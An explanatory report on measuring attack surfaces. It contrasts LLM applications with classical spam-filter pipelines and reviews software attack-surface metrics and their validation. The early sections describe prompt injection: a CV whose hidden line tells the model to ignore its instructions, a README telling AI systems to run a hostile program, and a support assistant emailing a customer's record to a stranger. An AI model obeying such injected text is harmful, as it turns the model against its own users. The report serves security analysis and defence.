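# Measuring the attack surface of LLM applications and of classical machine learning pipelines

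## What is an attack surface, and which two kinds of system are compared here?

An attack surface is the part of a computer system that an attacker can use to send data in or get data out. The security glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, defines it as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Developers try to keep the attack surface small because a programming error does less harm if few outsiders can reach it.

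The idea of an attack surface developed around ordinary software such as operating systems and web servers. It is harder to apply to large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more text. Companies connect these models to mailboxes, databases and websites, where strangers can write something that ends up in the model's input. Older machine learning systems, such as spam filters, also take in data from strangers, but in different places and with a narrower range of effects. Comparing the two kinds of system requires some vocabulary from software security.

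### Terms from software security

*A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) divides the attack surface into functions, channels and stored data. It also defines a metric that weighs the harm each allows against the access an attacker must first gain, but the basic terms are useful without the metric.

In a web server that runs an online shop, an entry point is a function through which data enters the server from outside. The function that accepts a customer's login details is a direct entry point because it receives them straight from outside. It passes them to a function that checks the password, which is therefore an indirect entry point. Exit points work the same way for data leaving the server. Examples are the function that sends an order confirmation and a function that writes to a log file.

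A function can be an entry point even when the system itself starts the exchange. Suppose the shop's server requests a delivery date from a courier company's system. Manadhata and Wing count the function that makes the request as an exit point, because it sends data out, and as an entry point, because it receives the response. This matters for LLM applications because many of their tools request text from other systems.

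A channel is the means by which an outsider connects to the system. The shop's channel is the network socket on which the server accepts web traffic. In other systems, it might be a mailbox or a tool connection. In Manadhata and Wing's model, every channel is associated with at least one direct entry or exit point, because an attacker can't use a connection that leads to no function.

An untrusted data item is stored data that both the system and an attacker can read or write, such as a file, a cookie or a database record. For example, a customer might write a product review on Monday that the server reads from the database on Friday, so an attacker does not have to be connected when the server takes in the data. The item is called untrusted because of who can read or write it, so even an honest review is untrusted.

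A trust boundary is a line in the system's design where data or control passes between parties or components with different levels of trust. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a guide for developers, gives as examples the line between the public internet and a private network and the line between two operating system processes. Calls that cross such a line often need authentication and authorisation, and the receiving program may have to validate or block the data.

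An attack surface is different from a *vulnerability*, which NIST describes as a weakness that a threat source could exploit. The shop's login form is part of the attack surface from the day the shop opens, and it remains so after a programmer has fixed its last bug, because strangers can still send it data. Manadhata and Wing state that a large attack surface measurement does not imply many vulnerabilities. In their account, a larger measurement indicates that an attacker will probably need less effort to exploit whatever vulnerabilities exist, and will do more damage.

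Risk, unlike attack surface, accounts for how likely an event is, and NIST defines it as typically a function of that likelihood and the harm the event would do. Manadhata and Wing leave the attacker's skill and resources out of their model, so the attack surface depends on the system's design and the environment it runs in. A bank and a bakery that run the same web server in the same configuration have the same attack surface but quite different risks.

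### A classical machine learning pipeline

A classical machine learning pipeline collects data, trains a model for a fixed prediction task and returns a label or a score. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, calls this predictive AI and separates its training stage from its deployment stage.

Before training, someone has to gather examples and, in the most familiar set-up, label them with the right answers. For a spam filter, the examples are old emails labelled "spam" or "not spam". A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to minimise a loss function, which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. After testing, the operator deploys the model and feeds it new emails without labels, a step called inference. The model outputs a category or a number, and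 another program acts on it, for instance by moving the email to a junk folder.

During training, attackers may control some of the examples or labels, which lets them poison the model by teaching it something false. Once the model is deployed, they may alter an input until the model misjudges it, or send many queries to learn about the model and its training data. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks on spam classification to 2008, two years after similar attacks on software that detected computer worms.

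The model outputs only a label or a score, whatever the attacker writes. An email containing the sentence "forward this to everyone in the address book" may shift the score slightly, but the model cannot forward anything. A wrong score can do damage only through the programs that act on it.

### An LLM application

An LLM application is a program in which a large language model reads text from several sources and may call tools. The developer supplies a system prompt, which contains instructions that describe the application's job and usually comes before everything else, including the user's questions. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a prompt that tells the model to be a helpful, concise financial assistant.

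Many applications add retrieval, which fetches stored documents and adds them to the text the model reads. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on LLM systems that use tools, describes the usual mechanism. The retriever converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, searches an index for passages with similar numbers, and appends the best matches to the model's input. The model can then answer from a company's own files without retraining.

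Tools are functions that the application runs when the model's output calls for them, such as a web browser, a database query or a program that sends email. An LLM application that chooses and carries out a series of such calls is an agent. Dehghantanha describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, selects a tool, executes the call and updates its record of the task, repeating until it reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue. The result of each call becomes part of the input for the next decision.

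Some applications also have memory. *Context*, a page in the documentation of the agent software OpenClaw, distinguishes memory, which can be stored on disk and reloaded later, from context, which is the model's current input. In the terms above, stored memory is an untrusted data item whenever an attacker can get something written into it.

LLM applications often connect to tools and data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits when it released the current version in July. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes the application as a host that creates a separate client for each server it connects to. Servers can offer tools, data and ready-made prompts. By design, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into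 other servers, and the host enforces those boundaries. But the host also combines the context it receives from all the servers.

All of this text ends up in the context window, the single sequence that the model reads before it produces output. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, likens the window to working memory, separate from the model's training data. Everything in a request to Claude counts towards the window, including the system prompt, messages, tool results, documents and tool definitions. The window holds up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), depending on the model. Text from two MCP servers that have no access to each other may therefore appear side by side in the model's input.

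The reason is that an LLM generates text by repeatedly computing which token is likely to come next, given the tokens so far, and adding one. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that at this level there is no difference between data and instructions, because "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can make some attacks harder by putting markers around an email to show where it begins and ends, or by training the model to give the system prompt priority. But the markers are still tokens in the same sequence, and the priority is only a learned tendency.

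### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker is a user who types the text into the application. For example, a customer might persuade a company's chatbot to reveal its system prompt.

Prompt injection is indirect when the text arrives in content that the model was given to process. David C's example is a recruitment system that asks an LLM to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system. The harm in this example is a bad judgement, but a model with tools can also take harmful actions. Dehghantanha imagines a user asking a coding assistant to find and set up a popular software project. The project's README file contains a sentence telling AI systems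 to download and run a program from a hostile site. If the assistant treats that sentence as part of its task, it runs the program on the user's machine. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the victim of an indirect injection is often the application's own user.

Vassilev and colleagues liken the underlying flaw to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. David C agrees that the two look alike but warns against expecting the same fix to work. Programmers stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. An LLM has no separate slot for such text. He concludes that there may never be a complete fix, and that designers should limit what a successful attacker gains.

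He therefore prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone can manipulate into misusing privileges they don't have themselves. On this view, the damage is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, but it is convenient for measurement because it gives an upper limit on the harm without any estimate of how often injections succeed.

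### Two example systems

This report uses two small invented systems as examples. The mail filter is a classical pipeline that scores incoming email for spam. The support assistant is an LLM application that helps a company's staff answer customers.

| System | Function | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Mail filter | `receive_mail` | Takes in incoming email, which anyone can send |
| Mail filter | `take_user_report` | Lets registered customers correct the filter's labels |
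| Mail filter | `import_training_data` | Lets staff, and only staff, load examples for training |
| Mail filter | `return_score` | Returns the spam score for a message |
| Support assistant | `read_email` | Reads messages to the support address, where anyone may write |
| Support assistant | `fetch_page` | Fetches help pages, on which registered customers can comment |
| Support assistant | `staff_chat` | Takes questions and instructions from staff |
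| Support assistant | `query_db` | Looks up customer records |
| Support assistant | `send_email` | Sends email |
| Support assistant | `render_reply` | Displays the answer as formatted text, which may load links |

The last function can leak data. When formatted text loads a link, the reader's browser contacts an outside server, and the link's address can carry that data to it.

Suppose a stranger sends the same email to both systems, asking the reader to look up another customer's address and send it to an outside account. In the mail filter, `receive_mail` takes in the message, the model computes a number, and `return_score` returns it. If a customer later corrects the label, the email may also slightly affect the next round of training. In the support assistant, `read_email` places the message in the context window alongside the system prompt and a staff member's latest request. If the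 model follows the stranger's request, `query_db` retrieves the record and `send_email` sends it out. Both functions have done what the developer built them to do, so a search for bugs in either would find nothing.

Both systems took in the stranger's email through a function open to everyone, so the stranger needed no special access. The systems differ in what the text could cause afterwards, which a count of open functions would miss. Manadhata and Wing use their metric to compare only similar systems, such as two versions of Windows or two file transfer servers, and leave other uses to future work. A spam filter and a support assistant do different jobs, and the attacker's text affects them by different routes, so it is unclear whether both can be measured on one scale.

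## How is attack surface measured in ordinary software?

The idea of measuring an attack surface comes from Microsoft. In *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, Howard (2003) advised readers to install only the product features they need, because this leaves less code open to future attack. He also devised the Relative Attack Surface Quotient, a score for comparing versions of Windows that is based on a list of Windows features. Manadhata and Wing later replaced the list with a definition that applies to software in general.

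### Howard's quotient for Windows

Howard calculated the quotient for seven versions of Windows using 17 "attack vectors", features that attackers are likely to exploit, such as open network sockets and guest accounts. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing added three vectors for scripts and small programs that the browser or mail program could run. They published results for five versions based on all 20 vectors.

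Every vector has a weight, and the quotient is the sum of the weights of all the instances on a running machine. These are some of the weights:

| Feature of Windows | Weight of each instance |
|---|---|
| Open socket | 1.0 |
| Open named pipe (a connection between programs) | 0.8 |
| Service | 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs as administrator |
| User account | 0.7, plus 0.9 if it has administrator rights and 0.9 if it is the guest account |
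| File that everyone may read, change or delete | 0.7 |

A machine with ten open sockets and one default service that runs as administrator would score 10 for the sockets and 2.1 for the service, or 12.1 in total. Howard based the weights on his own knowledge of Windows. Named pipes, for instance, have a slightly lower weight than sockets because outsiders generally can't reach them over the internet.

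To check the quotient, Howard and his co-authors applied Microsoft's security checklists to two systems running its web server. The quotient fell from 598.3 to 395.4 on Windows NT 4.0 and from 342.2 to 305.1 on Windows 2000. These drops are weak evidence for the quotient, because the checklists include steps to disable services and remove accounts, both of which the quotient counts.

Howard and colleagues themselves warned against reading much into the total and recommended comparing the count for each kind of feature separately. The total adds sockets to user accounts, which have no common unit, so two machines with different weaknesses can get the same score. It also treats the features as independent, so a socket adds 1.0 whether it belongs to an administrator's service or an ordinary user's, although the administrator's is more useful to an attacker.

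Microsoft was less careful when it marketed Windows Server 2003. At the launch, its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, said that the product had "60 percent less attack surface area by default" than an earlier version, Windows NT 4.0 with Service Pack 3. Coffee (2003), in *Lets Get Below the Surface of IT Measurements*, asked what the target was and what kinds of attack the figure covered. The figure also describes only the default configuration, and Howard and his co-authors point out that a system with a low score can become as insecure as the system it was compared with once the owner starts turning features on.

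Manadhata and Wing ran into a different problem when they tried Howard's method on four versions of Linux, three from Red Hat and one from Debian. Howard had not formally defined an attack vector, so they had no systematic way to find the ones in Linux. They searched public vulnerability bulletins for features that attackers often used and grouped them into 14 vectors. They also found no systematic way to choose weights, so they weighted every vector equally and compared the counts. Debian did well, in line with its reputation, but they concluded that the method needed a security expert to list the vectors and weight them.

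### A general definition of the attack surface

Manadhata and Wing define the attack surface by the movement of data. It includes every entry or exit point, whether or not anyone has attacked that point. To make this precise, they model the system and everything around it as input/output automata.

An automaton is a mathematical description of a machine that moves from one state to another by performing actions. It consists of the actions, the possible states, the starting states, and a list of the state changes each action can cause. Input actions bring data in from the environment, output actions send data out, and internal actions are invisible to outsiders. Each function in the program's code is one action.

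A system's environment consists of a user (who represents the attacker), a store of data such as files and cookies, and all other systems. Automata communicate through actions that have the same name. For example, the online shop's web server might have an input action `submit_login`. When the user's automaton performs its output action `submit_login`, the server performs its input action at the same moment and receives the login details.

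A direct entry point is an input action of the system that matches an output action of the user, the data store or another system. A direct exit point is an output action of the system that matches an input action of one of them.

Indirect entry points require a way to follow data inside the program. Each function has a precondition, which must hold before it can run, and a postcondition, which holds afterwards. An internal function is an indirect entry point if it satisfies two requirements with respect to some existing entry point:

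- The entry point's postcondition implies the internal function's precondition, so the internal function can run next.
- The same item of data appears in both conditions, so the internal function depends on what the entry point received.

In the shop, `submit_login` leaves a password in memory and `check_password` needs one, so `check_password` is an indirect entry point. A function that receives the password from `check_password` is also an indirect entry point, and so on along the chain. Indirect exit points form the same kind of chain, traced backwards from the function that sends the data out.

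Manadhata and Wing write the attack surface as a triple of sets, (M, C, I). M contains every entry point and exit point, C contains the channels, and I contains the untrusted data items.

### Why a larger surface allows more attacks

Manadhata and Wing call one system's attack surface larger than another's if its three sets contain everything in the other's three sets and at least one more item. They prove that, in the same environment and with all else equal, the system with the larger attack surface allows every potential attack that the other allows, and more.

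The proof concerns schedules, which are the sequences of actions in single runs of the system together with its environment. A potential attack is any schedule that includes at least one of the system's input or output actions. Suppose the shop's programmers add a wish-list function to the server and remove nothing. Every schedule of the old server is still possible on the new one. If the wish-list function is a direct entry point, something in the environment has a matching output action, so at least one schedule includes the new function and was impossible on the old server.

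A new indirect entry point gives the same result, because it can run after the entry point that supplies its data. A new channel does too, because every channel in the model belongs to at least one direct entry or exit point.

The definition of "potential attack" is broad and does not require harm. A customer who logs in and buys a kettle also produces a schedule with input and output actions, so the purchase counts as a potential attack. The theorem therefore establishes that a system with more entry and exit points gives outsiders more ways to interact with it.

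The theorem also applies only when one attack surface contains the other, as often happens with successive versions of a program. If one file server has an extra upload function and its competitor has an extra search function, neither surface contains the other, so Manadhata and Wing need numbers to compare the two servers.

### The damage potential-effort ratio

The weight of each resource (a function, channel or data item) is its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it. A function's damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, because an attacker who takes over the function gains that privilege. On Unix, the highest privilege, root, gives control of the whole machine. A channel's damage potential depends on its protocol, and a data item's depends on its type. For example, a file can contain a program, unlike an entry in the Windows registry.

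Effort depends on the access rights that the attacker must first obtain. Suppose root privilege has a value of 5, access without a login 1, and access after a login 3. A root function that anyone can call then has a ratio of 5/1 = 5, and the same function behind a login has a ratio of 5/3, or about 1.67.

A second theorem supports giving more weight to functions that have a higher privilege or are easier to reach. It concerns two systems with the same resources, where one function in the first has a higher privilege or is easier to reach than its counterpart in the second. The function in the first system has a weaker precondition, a stronger postcondition or both, so it can replace its counterpart in any schedule. Every potential attack on the second system is therefore also possible on the first.

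This theorem depends only on the order of the privileges and access rights, so it doesn't determine whether root should count as 5 or 50. Manadhata and Wing say the exact values are subjective and depend on the system and its environment. They argue informally for using a ratio, on the grounds that a higher privilege allows more functions to run after a given function and a lower effort allows more functions to run before it.

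The measurement of the whole system consists of three sums:

(sum of ratios over M, sum of ratios over C, sum of ratios over I)

The sums stay separate, so unlike Howard's quotient the metric never adds a socket to a file.

In ordinary risk analysis, the risk from a set of events is the sum of each event's probability multiplied by its consequence. In these sums, Manadhata and Wing treat the ratio as the consequence. The probability would be the chance that a function contains an exploitable vulnerability, but this is hard to estimate, so they assume it is 1 for every resource. That is prudent, since any function may have an undiscovered bug, but it also means that a design gets the same score whether its programmers are careful or careless. The score also doesn't depend on the attacker's skill.

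A sum can also understate the risk from a single very dangerous resource. Manadhata and Wing imagine one system with 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, and another with a single entry point with a ratio of 999. The first has the larger measurement, 1,000 against 999, although it is intuitively more secure. They do not expect such cases in practice because the metric compares only similar systems, which have comparable resources with comparable ratios.

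### Two mail servers

In *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) applied the metric to two servers for IMAP, the protocol mail programs use to read messages stored on a server. The servers, Courier and Cyrus, each had about 33,000 or 34,000 lines of relevant C code.

To find the direct entry and exit points, the researchers listed the standard C functions that a program must call to receive or send data, such as `read`. They counted any server function that contained one of these calls as a direct entry or exit point. They marked the places in the code where privileges changed and where the server checked a login, and a program then worked out the privilege and access rights of each function. A function that could run under two combinations of privilege and access counted twice. To find the channels and files, they ran each server in its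 default installation and watched what it opened. Each file also counted twice, once for reading and once for writing.

Indirect entry points were hard to count because the researchers found no tool that could follow data from one function to another. They included only some of the indirect entry points in the mail servers and none of the indirect exit points, so their figures are underestimates.

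For privilege, the researchers gave root the value 5, the special `cyrus` account 4 and an ordinary logged-in user 3. The `cyrus` account ranks above an ordinary user because it can read everyone's mail. For access, an administrator's rights had the value 4, a logged-in user's 3, and anonymous or unauthenticated access 1. The printed counts and weights give the following sums for the functions:

| Server | Privilege | Access needed | Entry and exit points | Ratio | Contribution |
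|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrus | `cyrus` | None | 40 | 4/1 | 160.00 |
| Cyrus | `cyrus` | Anonymous user | 35 | 4/1 | 140.00 |
| Cyrus | `cyrus` | Logged-in user | 35 | 4/3 | 46.67 |
| Cyrus | `cyrus` | Administrator | 37 | 4/4 | 37.00 |
| **Cyrus total** | | | **147** | | **383.67** |
| Courier | Root | None | 56 | 5/1 | 280.00 |
| Courier | Root | Logged-in user | 31 | 5/3 | 51.67 |
| Courier | Ordinary user | Logged-in user | 142 | 3/3 | 142.00 |
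| **Courier total** | | | **229** | | **473.67** |

Manadhata and colleagues report 383.60 for Cyrus, which differs only by rounding. They report 522.00 for Courier, but the terms of their sum add up to 473.67. Elsewhere they give Courier 239 entry and exit points, ten more than their table contains, so the table may have a misprint. Courier has the larger sum with either figure. Leaving out the indirect entry points lowers the totals to 343.00 for Cyrus and 417.67 for Courier, but Courier's is still larger.

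The researchers could not rank the channels' protocols by damage potential, so they gave every channel the value 1. Both servers have an ordinary and an encrypted network connection that anyone can reach, each with a ratio of 1, and a local connection with a ratio of 1/4. Cyrus has one more network connection, on which users edit their mail filters. The sums are therefore 2.25 for Courier and 3.25 for Cyrus.

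All the untrusted data items were files. Courier's 74 root-only items had a ratio of 1/5 each, its 13 items for logged-in users had 1/3, and its 53 items open to everyone had 1. Their sum is 72.13, against 66.50 for Cyrus. The published measurements are:

| Server | Methods | Channels | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrus | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |
| Courier | 522.00 | 2.25 | 72.13 |

Cyrus has a smaller attack surface than Courier for methods and data, but a larger one for channels. The metric has no rule for combining the three, so an administrator has to decide which matters most. The researchers suggest Cyrus for administrators worried about an attacker gaining higher privileges on the machine, and Courier for those worried about the number of open channels.

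### How the choice of weights can reverse a ranking

The same researchers measured two servers for FTP, a protocol for transferring files, and published a method sum of 312.99 for ProFTPD and 392.33 for Wu-FTPD. Their printed tables match the Wu-FTPD figure but give 322.00 for ProFTPD. ProFTPD has the smaller sum either way.

They then tested how far this ranking depended on the weights. They kept the order of the privileges and access rights but varied the step between one level and the next from 1 to 20. Two of their results show the effect:

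| Step between privileges | Step between access rights | ProFTPD | Wu-FTPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 349.7 | 444.6 |
| 17 | 6 | 1785.3 | 1672.1 |

Both rows use the same list of functions and the same order of privileges. Much of the reversal comes from 29 entry and exit points in ProFTPD that run under a special `proftpd` account and need no login. They contribute 145 to the sum with the smaller privilege step and 580 with the larger one. Wu-FTPD has 55 entry and exit points that are just as easy to reach but run with the lowest privilege. That privilege has the value 3 in both rows, so they contribute 165 each time.

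Wu-FTPD had the larger surface when the privilege step was 1 or 2, and ProFTPD did when it was 15 or more, whatever values were assigned to the access rights. For steps in between, the result depended on the access-rights values. The researchers concluded that users should choose a medium privilege step, so that both privilege and access-rights values can affect the result. But their published comparison of the FTP servers used privilege values of 3, 4 and 5, a step of 1, at which Wu-FTPD always has the larger surface.

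For the mail servers, by contrast, Courier had the larger method sum under almost every choice of weights because it had many more entry and exit points. A plain count would have ranked the two servers the same way. In these two comparisons, the ranking depended on the subjective choice of weights only when the counts were fairly close.

### Measuring a commercial product

Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing tried the metric on a larger commercial system in *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Enterprise Software*. They measured three versions of a component of NetWeaver, a platform from the business software company SAP. The component stored no data that outsiders could reach and had a single channel, so they calculated only the method sum.

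All the code in NetWeaver runs with the same privilege, so the researchers based damage potential on where a function's data comes from instead. SAP had already listed possible attacks on the component and rated their severity. The average rating was 5 for attacks that used data supplied by a caller, 3 for stored data, and 1 for data from another system. The researchers converted these ratings into weights of 35, 18 and 1. They set effort at 1 for public functions and 18 for functions open only to other parts of NetWeaver.

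A function that takes two inputs from its caller and calls three functions in another system has a damage potential of 2 × 35 + 3 × 1 = 73. Its ratio is 73 if it is public but only about 4 if it is internal. A developer can therefore reduce the measurement sharply by making a public function internal, without changing what it does.

| Version | Public entry and exit points | Internal entry and exit points | Method sum |
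|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63 | 0 | 4649.00 |
| Second | 67 | 0 | 4687.00 |
| Third | 71 | 4 | 5298.44 |

The second version kept all the functions of the first and added more, so its measurement was larger, as the first theorem predicts. In the third version, SAP's developers made one public interface internal. That change alone would have reduced the sum, but new features added more than it removed.

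These figures are useful for comparing the three versions with one another. They can't show that the SAP component is more exposed than Courier, although 4649 is far larger than 522, because the two studies weight damage potential differently. The largest weight is 35 in one study and 5 in the other, and the weights represent the source of a function's data at SAP but the privilege of a function in the mail servers.

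## Do larger attack surface measurements go with more successful attacks?

The most direct test of the metric would be to measure many programs and compare the results with the successful attacks on each. Manadhata and colleagues left this to future work in 2007. In 2014, Nayak, Marino and colleagues wrote in *Some Vulnerabilities Are Different Than Others* that attack surface metrics still lacked validation on computers in everyday use. The existing evidence is less direct and relates parts of the metric to severity ratings, expert opinion, known vulnerabilities or attempted attacks.

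### The authors' own tests

Manadhata and Wing distinguish a measure, which describes a property, from a prediction system, which uses one property to estimate another. For example, the number of lines of code measures a program's length, and it becomes a prediction system when someone uses it to estimate complexity. Manadhata and Wing intend their metric to be both, so they tested the parts of its formula separately from its link with security risk.

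To test the parts of their attack surface measurement, Manadhata and colleagues collected 110 Microsoft Security Bulletins from January 2004 to February 2006. Each bulletin describes one or more vulnerabilities and what an attacker needs to exploit them, and rates their severity from Low to Critical. Many bulletins covered several vulnerabilities or gave different ratings for different versions of Windows, so the 110 bulletins yielded 202 observations. All 202 involved a function, 170 a channel and 108 a data item. Functions were almost bound to appear in every observation, since every software vulnerability is in some piece of code.

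They then used ordered logistic regression, which relates a ranked outcome to one or more numbers, to test whether a function's privilege and the access rights it required were associated with severity. Each extra point of privilege multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 2.6 (coefficient 0.948), and each extra point of required access multiplied them by about 0.56 (coefficient −0.584). Both results were very unlikely to be due to chance. But Microsoft bases its ratings on the impact of an exploit and the difficulty of carrying it out, which are close to damage potential and effort. The regression is therefore good evidence that the metric's weights resemble Microsoft's judgement, but much weaker evidence about what attackers do.

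The researchers also surveyed 20 experienced Linux administrators by email, 15 of them at universities. These were some of the responses:

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Functions are a suitable dimension of the attack surface | 95% | 0% |
| Channels are a suitable dimension | 95% | 0% |
| Data items are a suitable dimension | 85% | 0% |
| The damage potential-effort ratio indicates how likely an attack is to use a resource | 70% | 20% |
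| A function's privilege indicates damage potential | 90% | 0% |
| A channel's protocol indicates damage potential | 45% | 25% |

The results for protocols and for types of data were not statistically significant. Administrators who objected said the damage depends on the function that processes the data, so a file and a cookie are equally attractive to an attacker. The researchers concluded that perhaps every channel and data item should have a damage potential of 1.

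To test whether the measurement is linked to risk, Manadhata and Wing examined security patches for open source programs, including the Firefox browser and the ProFTPD file server. They expected the patches to lower the measurement because each removes an exploitable vulnerability, and most did. Correcting a bug inside a function changes the measurement only if the patch also removes an entry or exit point, lowers a privilege or restricts access, so the result suggests that programmers often repair vulnerabilities by making such changes. It doesn't show how often attackers had exploited the vulnerabilities.

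Manadhata and colleagues' evidence from real attacks consists of a few computer worms. One of them, Sasser, exploited a bug in a Windows interface that anyone could call on Windows 2000 and Windows XP. They report that Microsoft had restricted the interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003 to reduce the attack surface, and that Sasser did not affect that version. In the metric's terms, the restriction raised the attacker's effort. The case shows that such a change can stop an attack, but a few favourable examples aren't enough to estimate how often it does.

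### Crash reports as a map of reachable code

In *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces*, Theisen, Herzig and colleagues (2015) looked for an easier way to find the attack surface, including the indirect entry points that Manadhata and colleagues had struggled to count. When a program crashes, the operating system can save a stack trace, a list of the function calls that led to the crash. If a user's action led to the crash, outside data can probably reach the code in the trace.

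They collected traces from crashes of Windows 8 on customers' machines and from Microsoft's fuzzing, in which testers send a program malformed data. They discarded crashes caused by hardware faults and placed every binary (a compiled program file) that appeared in a trace on the approximate attack surface. The customers' crashes alone put 48.4% of the binaries on the surface, and those binaries contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. On average, a binary on the surface had about 19 times as many known vulnerabilities as one outside it, although nearly half of Windows is still a lot of code to review.

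The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict which binaries were vulnerable. Limiting it to the approximate attack surface helped a little, raising the share of vulnerable binaries it found from 7% to 10%. Half of the binaries it flagged were vulnerable, with or without this limit.

Code that crashes is faulty as well as reachable, so some of the overlap between crashes and vulnerabilities would occur even if reachability didn't matter. Theisen and colleagues also warn that relying on known vulnerabilities may favour code where people have found problems before. Their method classifies code only as on or off the attack surface, so it doesn't test the damage potential-effort ratio.

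### Attacks on computers in everyday use

Nayak and colleagues studied attempted attacks using nearly 300 million reports from 6.3 million computers over four years. Symantec's security products send these reports when they block an attack over the network. The researchers counted an attack only if the computer had the vulnerable product installed.

From these reports they calculated the *exercised attack surface*, the number of different vulnerabilities that attackers try to exploit on one computer in one month. It is usually far smaller than the number of vulnerabilities available. Attackers had exploited only about 15% of the known vulnerabilities in Windows, Internet Explorer, Microsoft Office and Adobe Reader. *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation* (Allodi, 2015) also used Symantec's data and found that fewer than 10% of the exploited vulnerabilities generally accounted for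 more than 90% of the attacks.

The number of exploited vulnerabilities was also a poor predictor of how many users were attacked. Internet Explorer 8 and Adobe Reader 9 each had 29, but attackers targeted Reader 9 on 24.2% of the computers that had it and Internet Explorer 8 on 0.04%.

Nayak and colleagues also compared computers with different combinations of Reader, Internet Explorer and Office. More installed software means more ways in, so this comes close to testing whether a larger surface attracts more kinds of attack. The averages leave out attacks on Windows itself:

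| Which of the three products were installed | Average exercised attack surface |
|---|---|
| Office | 0.00002 |
| Internet Explorer | 0.00125 |
| Internet Explorer and Office | 0.00068 |
| Reader | 0.02823 |
| All three | 0.03195 |

The average depended much more on which products a computer had than on how many. Computers with all three products had the highest average, but most of it came from Reader. Computers with Internet Explorer and Office had a lower average than those with Internet Explorer alone.

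The researchers examined the ten Windows vulnerabilities that attackers had targeted most, to see how many attacks owners could prevent by reducing the surface. Six were in components that an owner could switch off. Excluding attacks on the vulnerability used by the Conficker worm, switching off those components would have prevented 67.3% of the attacks. But that vulnerability accounted for 17.9 million attacks, and owners could not switch off the component that contained it. When those attacks are included, the share prevented falls to less than 1%.

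Newer versions of products often had a smaller exercised attack surface, but it is hard to say why. *Exploited Vulnerabilities and Exercised Attack Surfaces* (Dumitraș, 2014), a summary by one of the researchers, describes the change from Internet Explorer 6 to 7. Microsoft removed several old features to reduce the attack surface, and attackers exploited a smaller share of the known vulnerabilities. But the release also added a sandbox, which limits what malicious code can do after it gets in, so the data can't separate the two effects.

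All these figures describe attacks that Symantec's software blocked. The reports don't record whether a computer already had the relevant patch, so they can't show which attacks would have succeeded.

### Removing code without removing the means of attack

Debloating tools delete code that a program's users don't need. Researchers often judge these tools by how many *gadgets* they remove. A gadget is a short fragment of the program's own code that an attacker who has found a way to take control can chain with others, without supplying new code.

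*Is Less Really More?* (2019) challenges the assumption that fewer gadgets mean a smaller attack surface and better security. Removing gadgets helps only if an attack needs them and no remaining gadget does the same job. A program might lose half its gadgets and still contain everything an attacker needs, because attackers can manage with a small set. Debloating can even introduce new gadgets that are useful to attackers while the total falls, because deleting code changes how the remaining instructions fit together.

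*A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2023) measures what an attacker can do with the gadgets that remain after debloating. One score measures whether the gadgets are varied enough for a practical exploit, and another measures how easily an attacker can chain them. A tool can do badly on both scores even if it removes thousands of gadgets.

This is stronger evidence against gadget totals than against Manadhata and Wing's metric. Their metric counts functions that handle outside data, whereas an attacker can use a gadget from code that no outside data normally reaches. But the evidence illustrates how a developer can lower any count without removing the items that an attacker needs.

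### Security software and past attacks

Removing a security product can also reduce the attack surface. An antivirus program reads files from strangers, often with high privileges, so uninstalling it removes entry points and lowers the measurement. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) cites this problem as a reason to use the metric with caution. The best reply is that the antivirus program does add entry points, and that its benefits belong in a different measurement. Manadhata and colleagues present their metric as one of several that an organisation should use. This defence is reasonable, but it implies that a lower score alone doesn't make a computer safer.

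One might instead measure only the parts of the surface that attackers have used, but Pendleton and colleagues object that attackers may turn to other parts later. Nayak and colleagues found that Symantec had created 90% of its antivirus signatures for exploits within 94 days of the vulnerability's disclosure, so a known vulnerability that attackers have ignored for a year is less worrying than a new one. This finding doesn't apply to undiscovered vulnerabilities, which are the main reason for measuring the whole surface. Nayak and colleagues suggest combining their figures with existing metrics.

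### Six meanings of "attack surface"

Some of the conflicting evidence comes from researchers measuring different things. Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Surface Definitions*, reviewed 644 works that used the term. In 71% of them, the writers neither defined it nor cited a definition. The reviewers found 48 definitions in the rest and sorted those that other works had cited into six groups:

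| Group | What makes up the attack surface |
|---|---|
| Methods | Functions, channels and data |
| Adversaries | All the ways an attacker could cause damage |
| Flows | The paths of data and control through the system |
| Features | A list of specific features open to attack, such as ports and services |
| Barriers | The defences that prevent attacks |
| Reachable vulnerabilities | The vulnerabilities that outsiders can reach |

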